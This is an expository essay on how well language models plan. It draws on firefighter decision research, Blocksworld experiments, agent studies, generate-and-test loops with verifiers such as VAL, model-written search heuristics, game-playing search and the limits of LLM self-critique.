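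The crew put the belt on her, and she slipped through it, because ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. Another crew had raised a ladder underneath and caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have worked. The commander had correctly rejected the harness after imagining its use, but had then wrongly imagined that the belt would work, and never tested the rope because it hadn't come to mind.

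Even the officers who acted at once could check events against the expectations that came with a familiar pattern. One led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The room was also getting very hot and strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think the warning came from the mismatch between what happened and what usually happens.

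These are memories, some several years old, and the officers may have forgotten options they briefly considered. The researchers did not formally measure whether different people would classify the same decision the same way. They also studied how the officers chose, not how well. The results show that experienced people can give a coherent account of difficult work in which comparing options plays a small part, but not that comparing options would have been worse.

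### How much people search

Fire officers cannot examine every option while a building burns, but people also search selectively when there is no emergency. Klein and colleagues compare the officers to the chess grandmasters whom the psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied. These grandmasters would pick a favourite move and explore it more and more deeply, instead of looking briefly at every move.

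In a 2012 experiment, Quentin Huys and colleagues had people plan short routes through six positions. Each position offered two moves, and each move won or lost a known amount of money. There were only 64 possible six-move routes from any starting position, but people tended to stop thinking a route through once it reached a large loss, even when later moves would have more than made up for it.

Ruling out a route because of its first bad step is a crude check that saves effort but sometimes discards the best plan. A classical planner with enough time and memory can be more thorough. Still, it would be hard to argue that the people in the experiment weren't planning, since thinking ahead about the losses led them to reject those routes.

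More thorough methods help only if there is time for them. Klein and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which training in systematic decision methods improved people's performance when they had enough time, but neither study found a benefit when time was short.

### Letting the world do the checking

A planner that leaves steps open can find out whether they work by trying them. Researchers call this planning by acting. The agent plans a little, acts, looks at the result, and plans again. Execution then partly verifies the plan, and it can catch problems that VAL misses because they aren't in the model VAL checks against. If a block is slippery, for example, the builder will find out when she picks it up.

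Trying a step without checking it first makes sense when a mistake would do little harm and the agent would notice it and could reverse it. The three-block puzzle is ideal for this if the arm doesn't carry out impossible moves. A builder who tries to pick up A while C is on top of it loses a second and learns that she must move C first. But if the attempt would scatter the blocks, she should check the step before trying it.

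The fires show why noticing matters. At a plastics factory, the commander knew that if the water was reaching the source of the fire, the smoke would turn whitish within a minute. It didn't, so the crew looked further inside. At a chemical plant, another commander used water to cool the storage tanks and then put foam on the fire, which seemed to work. Meanwhile, runoff was seeping into the basement of the building next door, creating a new hazard. The commander called for more crews after discovering the runoff, but carrying out the plan had not revealed it before then.

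Looking around before acting also delays the response. At a restaurant fire, one commander went down to the lower basement to find the source before bringing a hose crew, then had to run back up several flights of stairs and lead the crew down while the fire kept burning. Another commander, halfway through an inspection at a factory, saw flames coming through a wall and attacked them immediately.

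Some actions, like a bad push in Sokoban, can't be undone. The commander at the car crash couldn't move the driver one way, see whether it caused an injury, and start again, so running through the rescue in advance was worth the few seconds it took. The same reasoning applies to the steps within a single plan. A couple can leave the playlist until the day before the wedding, but they should check the date with their families before paying a nonrefundable deposit.

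### Agents that rarely look

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (October 2026) checked plans written in advance and also tested the same four models as agents. The models made 1,800 attempts at 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. In 1,200 attempts, the model had to write a full plan in advance. In the other 600, it worked step by step in a simulation, where it could look up the rules, ask for the current state, take an action, or announce that it had finished. An impossible action ended the attempt immediately.

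The researchers prove that acting step by step need not do worse than planning first. An agent can begin with four requests, for the goal, the objects, the rules and the current state. These give it the same information as a model that must write a full plan, so it can work out the same plan internally, carry out the steps one by one and announce that it has finished. Nothing in the simulation changes unless the agent acts, so a valid written plan will also work when carried out there.

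The agent also needs enough turns. The limit was 20 turns or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was greater. With the three blocks, the agent would use four turns to ask, six to act and one to finish, or 11 in total. Checking the state before every move would bring the total to 17. Every valid plan that the models wrote in advance would also have fitted within the limit.

Every model did worse when it acted step by step. The agents used ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between writing brief reasoning and making one request or move. Another version added a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each proposed move. The table shows the share of the 40 possible tasks that each model solved.

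| Model | Plan in advance, simple prompt | Plan in advance, best prompt | Step by step, ReAct | Step by step, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The best result fell from 77.5% to 40%. The agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to look when unsure. In more than half of the attempts in which an agent acted, it never looked.

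A perfect agent could have kept track of every change without looking at the state. But about two-thirds of the attempts at possible tasks ended with an impossible action, and looking would have exposed most of these mistakes. Failure to look can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models that planned in advance couldn't look at all and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs they seldom checked.

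These agents made partial plans of the kind Bratman describes, but lacked the habits that make such plans safe. Mistakes in the simulation were fatal, and an agent shouldn't use its actions as experiments when that is so. The researchers acknowledge that a simulation that only refused impossible moves would have been easier for the agents, but nobody knows how many of their failures they would then have repaired.

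Adding a critic didn't help. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with a critic and 67% without one. The critic had the same history as the agent and no access to the state, so it had no independent way to catch a false belief. It also used up turns by rejecting moves, and 15% of attempts with a critic ran out of turns, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct. This is a narrow test of self-critique, since a critic with access to the state might have done better.

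A sensible planner also gives up a goal it can see is out of reach. The models did so in only 8.9% of attempts at the impossible tasks, and the critic version never did. Some of these tasks were small alterations of possible ones, such as a delivery to a city after the researchers had removed its only truck. More than half of the successes among the plans written in advance came from one task in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at possible tasks, a model wrongly called the task impossible only once.

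The study used older models without trained reasoning and ran each combination of model, method and task only once. The proof would still hold for a newer agent in the same simulation, but the success rates might be very different. A reasoning model could well write out a full plan before its first move, as the proof suggests it should.

### Declared plans and executed plans

If a plan is a commitment, an agent that writes one down should let it guide its later actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three open models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* These models are newer than those in the October study, though none is among the strongest of late 2026. The tasks included doing simulated housework, using websites, and fixing faults in real software.

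Each model first wrote a plan, then received it back as part of its instructions while it worked in a ReAct loop. A program checked whether the model had carried out all the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The models kept to their plans in 22% to 27% of attempts at housework and 12% to 25% of attempts at software repair. The rate was higher on one of the two sets of website tasks, at 42% to 68%.

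The models followed long plans least often. In housework, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable when one missing step counts as failure, but this drop was steeper than a constant chance of missing each step would produce. A model with an 85% chance of carrying out each step would complete five steps about 44% of the time and seven steps about 32% of the time.

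The program's verdicts call for some caution. When two people judged 100 of the housework attempts, the program agreed with them only weakly, and the two people agreed with each other barely more. Judging whether an action carries out a step is evidently difficult.

Writing a plan first also made little difference to success. DeepSeek's model completed 44% of the housework tasks without a written plan and 48% with one. In software repair, its score fell from 38% to 36%. The plans seem to have had little of the guiding role that Bratman and colleagues give to an adopted plan.

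The results changed when Oota and colleagues used a program to enforce the structure of the plan. In one version, the model divided the task into smaller goals and handed each to a separate worker. DeepSeek's model then completed 84% of the housework tasks. Another version reached 92%, but part of its advantage came from making several complete attempts and picking the best.

One version of the enforced plan followed its original steps to the end, while another revised the remaining steps after each action. Revision helps only if the agent does it well, and the results varied by task and model. It helped all three models with housework, raising the DeepSeek model's score from 56% to 63%. In software repair, it helped the DeepSeek model a little and hurt the other two. The Gemma model solved 25% of the software tasks with a fixed plan and 17% when it kept revising.

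Failing to follow a plan isn't always a fault. If an agent plans to look for a mug in the cupboard and then sees one on the table, it should skip the cupboard. The checking program would count that as a broken plan, just as if the agent had forgotten the cupboard. On Bratman's account the two cases are very different, because the first agent changed its plan for a reason and the second lost track of it.

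## What verifiers and search add to a language model

DeepSeek's model did far better at household tasks when an ordinary program made it follow its plan. Ordinary programs can also reject bad plans or do the whole search for a good one, which leaves the language model with much less planning to do.

Take the three-block puzzle again, with C on A and a tower of A on B on C to build. Four designs could produce a plan for it:

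| Design | Where candidates come from | When something checks them | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | the model writes all six steps | never, unless the model does it | none | one answer |
| Generate-and-test | the model writes whole plans | after each plan is finished | every plan it returns is valid, but it may return none | one answer per attempt, and somebody has to supply the verifier |
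| State-space search | a program tries out applicable actions | before it adds each action | sound, and complete given enough time and memory | at most 22 states here, but vastly more with more blocks |
| Guided search | the same program, starting with the most promising states | before it adds each action | the same, provided it only postpones unpromising states | someone or something has to produce the estimate, but a good one saves a lot of searching |

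All these guarantees are relative to the action model.

### Round the LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati's proposal, is a form of generate-and-test. Its designers call the verifiers "critics". With VAL as the main critic, a run on the three blocks might go like this:

1. The model receives the rules, the starting position and the goal, and writes a candidate. Suppose it is Candidate 1, which begins with "pick up A".
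2. If a critic needs the plan in another format, a translator converts it. The language model can do this job too.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct. VAL reports that the first step is impossible because A isn't clear.
4. Soft critics judge matters of style, such as whether a person would find the plan easy to follow.
5. A controller combines the complaints into a new prompt.
6. The model writes another candidate, perhaps Candidate 2. VAL now reports that B isn't on C, and the loop continues.
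7. The loop stops when every hard critic accepts a candidate, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

A verifier's feedback can be a simple rejection, one error, a list of every error, or a suggested repair. Kambhampati and colleagues let a language model act as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because the system's soundness comes from the hard critics. A sound verifier rejects every invalid plan, however bad the model's candidates are.

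Nothing in the loop ensures that the model proposes a valid plan, though. If it keeps putting A on B first, VAL will keep rejecting its candidates, and the user will get no plan even though a six-step one exists. Completeness therefore depends on the model. The controller can help a little by prompting it for a different kind of plan.

For Blocksworld, a classical planner finds a plan with far less computation than the generate-and-test loop. Kambhampati and colleagues intend the loop for problems for which nobody has a planner but people can write tests. For example, one program could check a wedding plan against the budget and another could check it against the band's calendar. Running two checks on the same plan is much easier than combining two planners.

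### Forty-one out of fifty

Kambhampati's group first tried this with GPT-4 in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), giving it 50 tasks from each of three domains and up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks (82%) and 35 in Logistics (70%), where trucks and planes deliver packages. In the version of Blocksworld with misleading names, it solved only 5 (10%).

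The 82% is not GPT-4's overall score with a verifier, because the researchers tested only tasks that GPT-4 had already failed. GPT-4 had solved 34.3% of Blocksworld tasks without help, so solving 82% of the rest would bring its total to about 88%. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) also reports 88% for GPT-4 with VAL on 100 random tasks, and 55% when GPT-4 critiqued its own plans.

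The renamed tasks were a different matter. VAL's complaints were just as accurate there, but GPT-4 could seldom produce a plan that met them.

GPT-4's plans were also less useful when given to people than when VAL checked them. In the same study, 48 people worked on a Blocksworld problem with a plan suggested by GPT-4, and 49 worked on one without. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or effort. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong plan.

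### How far repeated tries go

Suppose a generator has probability *p* of writing a valid plan on each try, the tries are independent, and the verifier accepts exactly the valid plans. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of getting at least one valid plan is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose each plan a language model proposes has an independent probability *p* of being valid. With *p* = 0.3, ten tries produce at least one valid plan about 97% of the time. With *p* = 0.01, fifteen tries do so only about 14% of the time, and with *p* = 0, no number of tries will help. Even when *p* = 0.3, the user needs the verifier to tell which of the ten plans are valid.

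Real tries aren't independent, and an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it was right 4% of the time on average. If every try had an independent 4% chance of success, 100 tries per puzzle should have solved 98% of the puzzles. They solved 49%, so GPT-4's chance of success on many of the puzzles must have been close to zero.

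But feedback can raise *p* from one round to the next. If VAL reports that A isn't clear, for example, the model's next try may be better than its last.

### o1 with a verifier

Valmeekam and colleagues put OpenAI's o1-preview into the loop and tested it on five sets of hard problems. Only Blocksworld and Sokoban are, strictly speaking, planning problems. The others involve satisfying constraints, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The "formula" column gives the result expected if each round were an independent try with the model's unaided success rate.

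| Problems | o1-preview alone | Rounds | Formula | With a verifier | Cost alone | Cost with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 7 | 85% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 7 | 61% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 10 | over 99% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 10 | 65% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 4 | 15% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

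When some problems in a set are harder than others, independent tries always do worse than the formula predicts. o1-preview's Blocksworld score is well above the prediction, which is fairly good evidence that it used the verifier's comments. Its Sokoban score is below the prediction, so it probably couldn't solve some of the puzzles whatever feedback it got. Its travel planning score matches the prediction exactly, but this may be a coincidence, with useful feedback raising the score about as much as the hardest requests lowered it.

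The travel problems were 180 requests for itineraries of three to seven days, with conditions such as a maximum budget. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of requests to models without reasoning training. Within ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 4.4% to 25%. The formula predicts 58% and 37%, so both models must have got stuck on many requests. o1-preview started only slightly ahead of GPT-4o but gained far more from the same number of rounds.

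The critics in Gundawar and colleagues' experiment came from the benchmark's own marking code, so any itinerary they accepted was bound to count as correct. But a real traveller may care about things the code doesn't check.

A verifier can sometimes replace a better model. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, solved 94% of a set of meeting-scheduling problems by itself, at a cost of $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model without reasoning training, solved 97% for $2.48 when it had up to 50 rounds with a verifier. This works only if the model has a reasonable chance of eventually finding the answer. In Sokoban, a verifier raised o1-mini's success rate only from 10.9% to 12.7%.

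### Twenty-two states

In generate-and-test, the model may write a long plan whose first step is wrong. State-space search avoids this by checking every action before building on it.

For the three blocks, a simple forward search starts from the initial state, where only two of the 18 actions are applicable, unstacking C from A and picking up B. The search records the state each one produces and continues from there. After two actions, it has found three new arrangements: all the blocks on the table, C on B, and B on C on A.

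The last of these is the tower with A at the bottom. The only possible move from there is to take B off again, which leads back to a state the search has already recorded, so it stops exploring in that direction without having to identify the tower as a dead end. After six actions it finds A on B on C and returns the steps that led there.

The puzzle has only 22 states, 13 with the arm empty and 9 with the arm holding a block. There are 34 million sequences of six actions, but most contain an impossible step, and many of the rest pass through the same states. The search discards impossible actions and repeated states, so it avoids nearly all of these sequences.

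With more blocks, the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable, so practical planners need a way to choose which states to explore first. Fast Downward, the classical planner Valmeekam and colleagues used for comparison, solved all 600 of the small Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, whether the names were ordinary or misleading. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names and 83 with misleading ones.

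### Models that write the estimate

Most planners use a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, to choose where to search first. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. Experts usually design these functions, but in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write them as Python code.

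DeepSeek-R1's function for Blocksworld goes through the blocks that the goal mentions. For each one in the wrong place, it adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it. The goal of the three-block puzzle specifies where A and B belong, which gives these scores:

| Arrangement | A | B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on A, B on the table (the start) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All three on the table | 1 | 1 | 2 |
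| B on C on A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A on B, C on the table (where Candidate 2 ends) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B on C, A on the table | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A on B on C (the goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate steers the search away from both tempting mistakes, because the tower with A at the bottom scores worse than the start, and putting A on B too early scores worse than putting B on C.

A bad estimate can slow the search by sending it to poor states first, but it can't make the plan invalid, because the planner still applies only legal actions and tests the goal itself. The one serious danger is an infinite estimate for a state from which the goal is reachable, because the planner then never returns to that state. The researchers' prompt therefore included a reminder to keep the value finite for every such state.

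Each model wrote 25 heuristic functions for each of eight domains. The researchers tested them on small training tasks, kept the best one for each domain, and used it on 90 larger tasks in that domain. With DeepSeek-R1's functions, a slow planner written for teaching solved 373 of the 720 larger tasks, compared with 243 using a standard heuristic called FF. Fast Downward, a much faster planner, solved 324 with the best of six established heuristics.

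The gains were uneven. The planner solved 66 Blocksworld tasks instead of 24 and 70 Spanner tasks instead of 30, but only 4 Floortile tasks instead of 10. About one in twelve of DeepSeek-R1's functions crashed on every training task, so testing them first was important. All 200 functions cost about $6 in total, and the planner could then solve new tasks without calling the language model.

In this design the language model supplies knowledge about the domain and the search alone assembles the plan, which is close to the division of labour Kambhampati recommends. But the function contains more than facts about actions. It penalises A for having C on top because C will have to move first, so it already captures some of how the parts of the problem interfere with each other.

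Other researchers have divided the work in similar ways. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes model-written estimates for problems that involve quantities, and the results often matched those of the best specialised planners. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares model-written estimates with model-written policies, which are programs that choose each action without searching. The policies were faster on simple problems, but search with estimates solved more of the complex ones.

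A language model can also suggest intermediate goals to a planner. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the three-block puzzle to explain a program that splits a problem into parts and detects conflicts between them. If a classical planner runs out of time on one part, a language model either chooses among the applicable actions or predicts a state for the planner to aim for next. Predicting states worked better than choosing actions.

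Even a faulty plan can be a useful start. In the 2023 study of GPT-4, the researchers gave its plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a plan until it is valid. In Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 when it started from nothing, and 20.1 when it started from a random plan. When the problems used misleading names, GPT-4's plans saved no steps.

### Tree of Thoughts

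Yao and colleagues' method resembles guided search, but the language model both proposes the steps and rates them. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might first propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A program keeps the five best proposals and prompts the model to continue from each. After three steps, one of the sequences should give a solution, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

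GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning. It still solved 45% when the program kept only one proposal at each step.

The method lacks both guarantees of state-space search. A Blocksworld planner computes the state that follows each action, but here the language model writes down which numbers are left and can get them wrong. A planner also keeps unpromising states so that it can return to them, whereas this program discards them, so wrongly judging one state "impossible" can eliminate the only solution.

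When Yao and colleagues tried the method on small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct grid impossible because it didn't recognize a rare word. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers stopped the program from discarding branches that GPT-4 rated impossible, it came across the solutions to four of the 20 crosswords, including three that the original version couldn't solve within its limit of 100 steps. But overall performance got worse, because the program spent more of its time on hopeless branches.

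Search clearly contributes to the results of Tree of Thoughts. When Yao and colleagues removed the program's ability to go back and try another branch, the share of correct crossword words fell from 60% to 20%. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore seem too harsh when they dismiss the tree as a way of producing varied prompts, with no deeper connection to search. They are right, though, that the method lacks guarantees. Checking the final answer with a few lines of arithmetic would make it sound for the Game of 24, but it would still be incomplete as long as it discarded branches permanently.

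### Go and chess, with and without search

In Go and chess, a program can check exactly whether a move is legal, but it usually has to estimate whether the move wins because it can't search to the end of the game. Search therefore doesn't guarantee a good move, but it still makes the program play much better.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses both to explore possible continuations. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network without search. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so with a gap of more than 2,000, the network alone would have practically no chance against the full program.

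Even without search, the network was still a strong player, with a rating close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that had used search to beat the European champion. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that an earlier AlphaGo network, also without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good open-source program that did search.

AlphaGo Zero's network got part of its strength from search during training. The system began with no knowledge of Go and learned by playing against itself, using the network and the search together (DeepMind, 2017). Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred. The network learned to guess much of what the search would find, which made the next round of search stronger.

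More search gradually improves play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that one network for the Go program KataGo had a rating of about 2,738 with no search, 3,063 with eight simulated continuations per move, and 4,500 with 512. Specially trained opponents could still beat it.

Chess programs show the same pattern. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included two well-known programs with and without their searches:

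| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network rates the position after each move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The researchers also trained their own network to play without search. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program, rate about 15 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 24 years on one processor, and trained the network to predict those ratings. In a game, the network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without examining the opponent's replies. Its Elo rating was 2,299 in the tournament and 2,895 in fast online games against people.

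Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the term because online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. They also found that training a network on chess puzzles alone improved its puzzle scores more than any other method they tried, but lowered its playing rating by about 260 points.

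The best networks still benefit from search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network that plays strongly without search and is also part of the full Leela program. Versions of Leela that combined this network with search outperformed the other entrants, including Stockfish, in several elite computer tournaments.

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is an awkward case for the view that planning requires a check. It compares all its legal moves before choosing one, so it evaluates candidates. But it never works out what would happen next, and relies on what it learned from billions of moves that Stockfish had already examined. A program that searches during the game can catch a mistake by looking ahead from the position on the board.

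### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof is much like a plan. It starts from accepted statements, every step must follow the rules, and the last line must be the theorem. Proof checkers such as Lean check a proof step by step, much as VAL checks a plan. Finding a proof can take years, but a computer can routinely check one written in Lean's language.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, a program from Google DeepMind, as an example of generate-and-test in mathematics. A deduction program derives everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the deduction program tries again. On 30 problems from mathematical olympiads, the deduction program solved 14 by itself and 25 with the language model's suggestions. A useless suggestion wasted time but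 couldn't produce a false proof.

Reasoning models can now do much more of a proof themselves. In AlphaGeometry, the language model contributes a few ideas and another program builds the proof around them. The reasoning model that Bubeck discussed with Quanta Magazine had to find the whole argument to solve a famous open problem.

A proof checker such as Lean can still examine an argument like that once someone has translated it into the checker's language. If Lean accepts it, mathematicians have a very good reason to trust the result, but few of them would say that Lean found the proof.

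## Whether language models can check their own plans

The eight-domain test relied on VAL to determine which of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans were valid. A user without VAL might ask Gemini to check which of its plans work. If its answers were reliable, one model could do both parts of generate-and-test, and Kambhampati's fifth premise, that language models judge solutions no better than they produce them, would be false.

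A standard reason to expect a model to judge plans better than it produces them is that checking a plan usually takes far less work than finding one.

### Twenty discs, a million moves

Checking a plan in a single pass takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the plan's length. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as Tom Bylander proved in the early 1990s. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others.

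Planning is hard partly because a plan can be far longer than the description of the task. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player can move only one disc at a time and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and more than a million for twenty. Each extra disc adds only a few lines to the PDDL file that describes the task, but it roughly doubles the length of the plan. Checking a million moves is still a lot of work, though it is easy compared with many searches.

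Nobody has proved that finding plans has to be slow, though most researchers believe that no method can solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time. The better-known P versus NP question, which concerns problems whose solutions are short and quick to check, is also open. Planning is a problem of that kind if plans are limited to a modest number of steps.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a verifier also has a generator, because they can propose candidates and test them one by one. Finding a solution therefore differs from checking one only in the amount of search required. Someone who can check Blocksworld plans but has no idea how to build a tower could try one sequence of actions after another until a plan passed. By the same reasoning, a language model that could check plans reliably could also plan, though perhaps very slowly.

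The argument that checking a plan is easier than finding one covers only the claim that a given plan works. Checking a claim that no plan exists is as hard as deciding whether one does, so the argument gives no reason to expect models to recognise impossible tasks. It is also weak for Blocksworld, the domain researchers have used most to test language models. Finding a valid plan there is easy too, because putting every block on the table first always works.

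### Recognising and recalling

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that computational complexity should be irrelevant to a system that retrieves its answers. Complexity theory measures the work an algorithm must do, and a system that reconstructs likely text may not be running an algorithm either to generate a plan or to check one. Similarly, someone who has memorised a famous chess game can recite its brilliant moves without being able to tell whether a beginner's move is legal.

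This is a good reply to anyone who infers from complexity alone that models must be good at checking, but it gives no reason to think they are bad at it. Experiments on recall suggest that models can be better at checking answers than producing them even when the task is only to retrieve facts. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. It distinguishes three kinds of gap. The computational gap comes from the amount of computation that search requires. The aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who recognises great prose but can't write it, and the factual gap is like that of someone who can't recall a name but recognises it on sight.

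To test how well models check facts, researchers taught eight open models invented ones, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answer collapsed, while their ability to recognise it faded more slowly and never fell as far. These tests require no search, so the models' advantage at recognising answers can't come from the complexity of searching for them.

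The advantage appeared only at intermediate levels of exposure, since models that had seen too little of a fact could neither produce nor recognise it, and those that had seen enough learned to do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

The open models also had a weakness that would be serious in a plan checker. After the researchers changed a fact through training, the models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. Every action in a plan changes some facts. In Candidate 2, B is clear at the start and covered at the end, and a checker that accepted both as true at once would miss why the plan fails. However, a plan changes facts within a single text rather than through training, so a model might handle those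 changes better.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested self-critique on a 2023 version of GPT-4, using 100 problems from each of four sets. After GPT-4 wrote an answer, they prompted it to judge whether the answer was right and, if not, to identify what was wrong. They then gave it this criticism along with all its earlier attempts, and repeated the process until GPT-4 approved an answer or had used 15 rounds.

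For comparison, the researchers replaced the self-critic with a sound verifier. They also tried a version with no criticism, where a program kept sending GPT-4 the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer.

| Problems | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier that reports the first error | Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
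| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Plain re-prompting worked about as well as detailed feedback on two of the four sets. The researchers concluded that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a sound verifier to choose among them. Ordinary Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well, because GPT-4 solved 60% when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error. Without the verifier, taking the most common of 15 answers gave almost the same scores as taking one.

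Self-critique improved results in Blocksworld and worsened them most in graph colouring. GPT-4 checked 500 proposed colourings and rejected 113 of the 118 that were correct. It would therefore almost certainly reject a correct first colouring and generate another, which would probably be wrong. Keeping the first answer would have produced much better results.

A little algebra shows when a critic helps. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is valid, *a* the chance that the critic accepts a valid one, and *b* the chance that it accepts an invalid one. Among the candidates it accepts, the share that are valid is

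*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The plans a model accepts are valid more often than the plans it proposes only if it accepts valid plans at a higher rate than invalid ones. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4% of the valid answers and 7% of the invalid ones, so its approval was no reason to trust a colouring. In Blocksworld, it accepted 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones. If 40% of the proposed plans were valid, these rates would make 75% of the accepted plans valid. Self-critique reached 55%, probably because some problems were so hard that GPT-4 wrote only invalid plans for them.

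Accuracy can overstate how good a critic is. GPT-4 correctly judged 79.6% of 500 Blocksworld plans with misleading names, but it accepted only three of the 103 valid plans. A critic that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%.

The critic's explanations were often wrong too. It cited connections that weren't in the graph and reported preconditions as unmet when they were satisfied. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong. GPT-4 received these explanations before its next attempt, so they could steer it away from a good answer.

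### Going through every action

A year or so later, the same kind of loop worked much better. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested models from October 2024 on 600 Blocksworld problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% with one answer and 85.5% when it criticised its own plans for up to ten rounds. When each verdict was a majority vote of five critiques, it solved 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the critic.

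Self-critique also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. The smaller Gemma 2 didn't improve at Blocksworld.

The critique prompt contained the action model and told the language model to follow VAL's procedure for each action: look up its preconditions, check that they hold, then apply the action and write down the new state.

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. They used 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, and Gemini's first plans were valid for about 56% of these problems.

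| What the critique prompt contained | Valid plans after up to ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Action model, three instructions, and an order to verify each action | 79.5% |
| The same without the action model | 74.4% |
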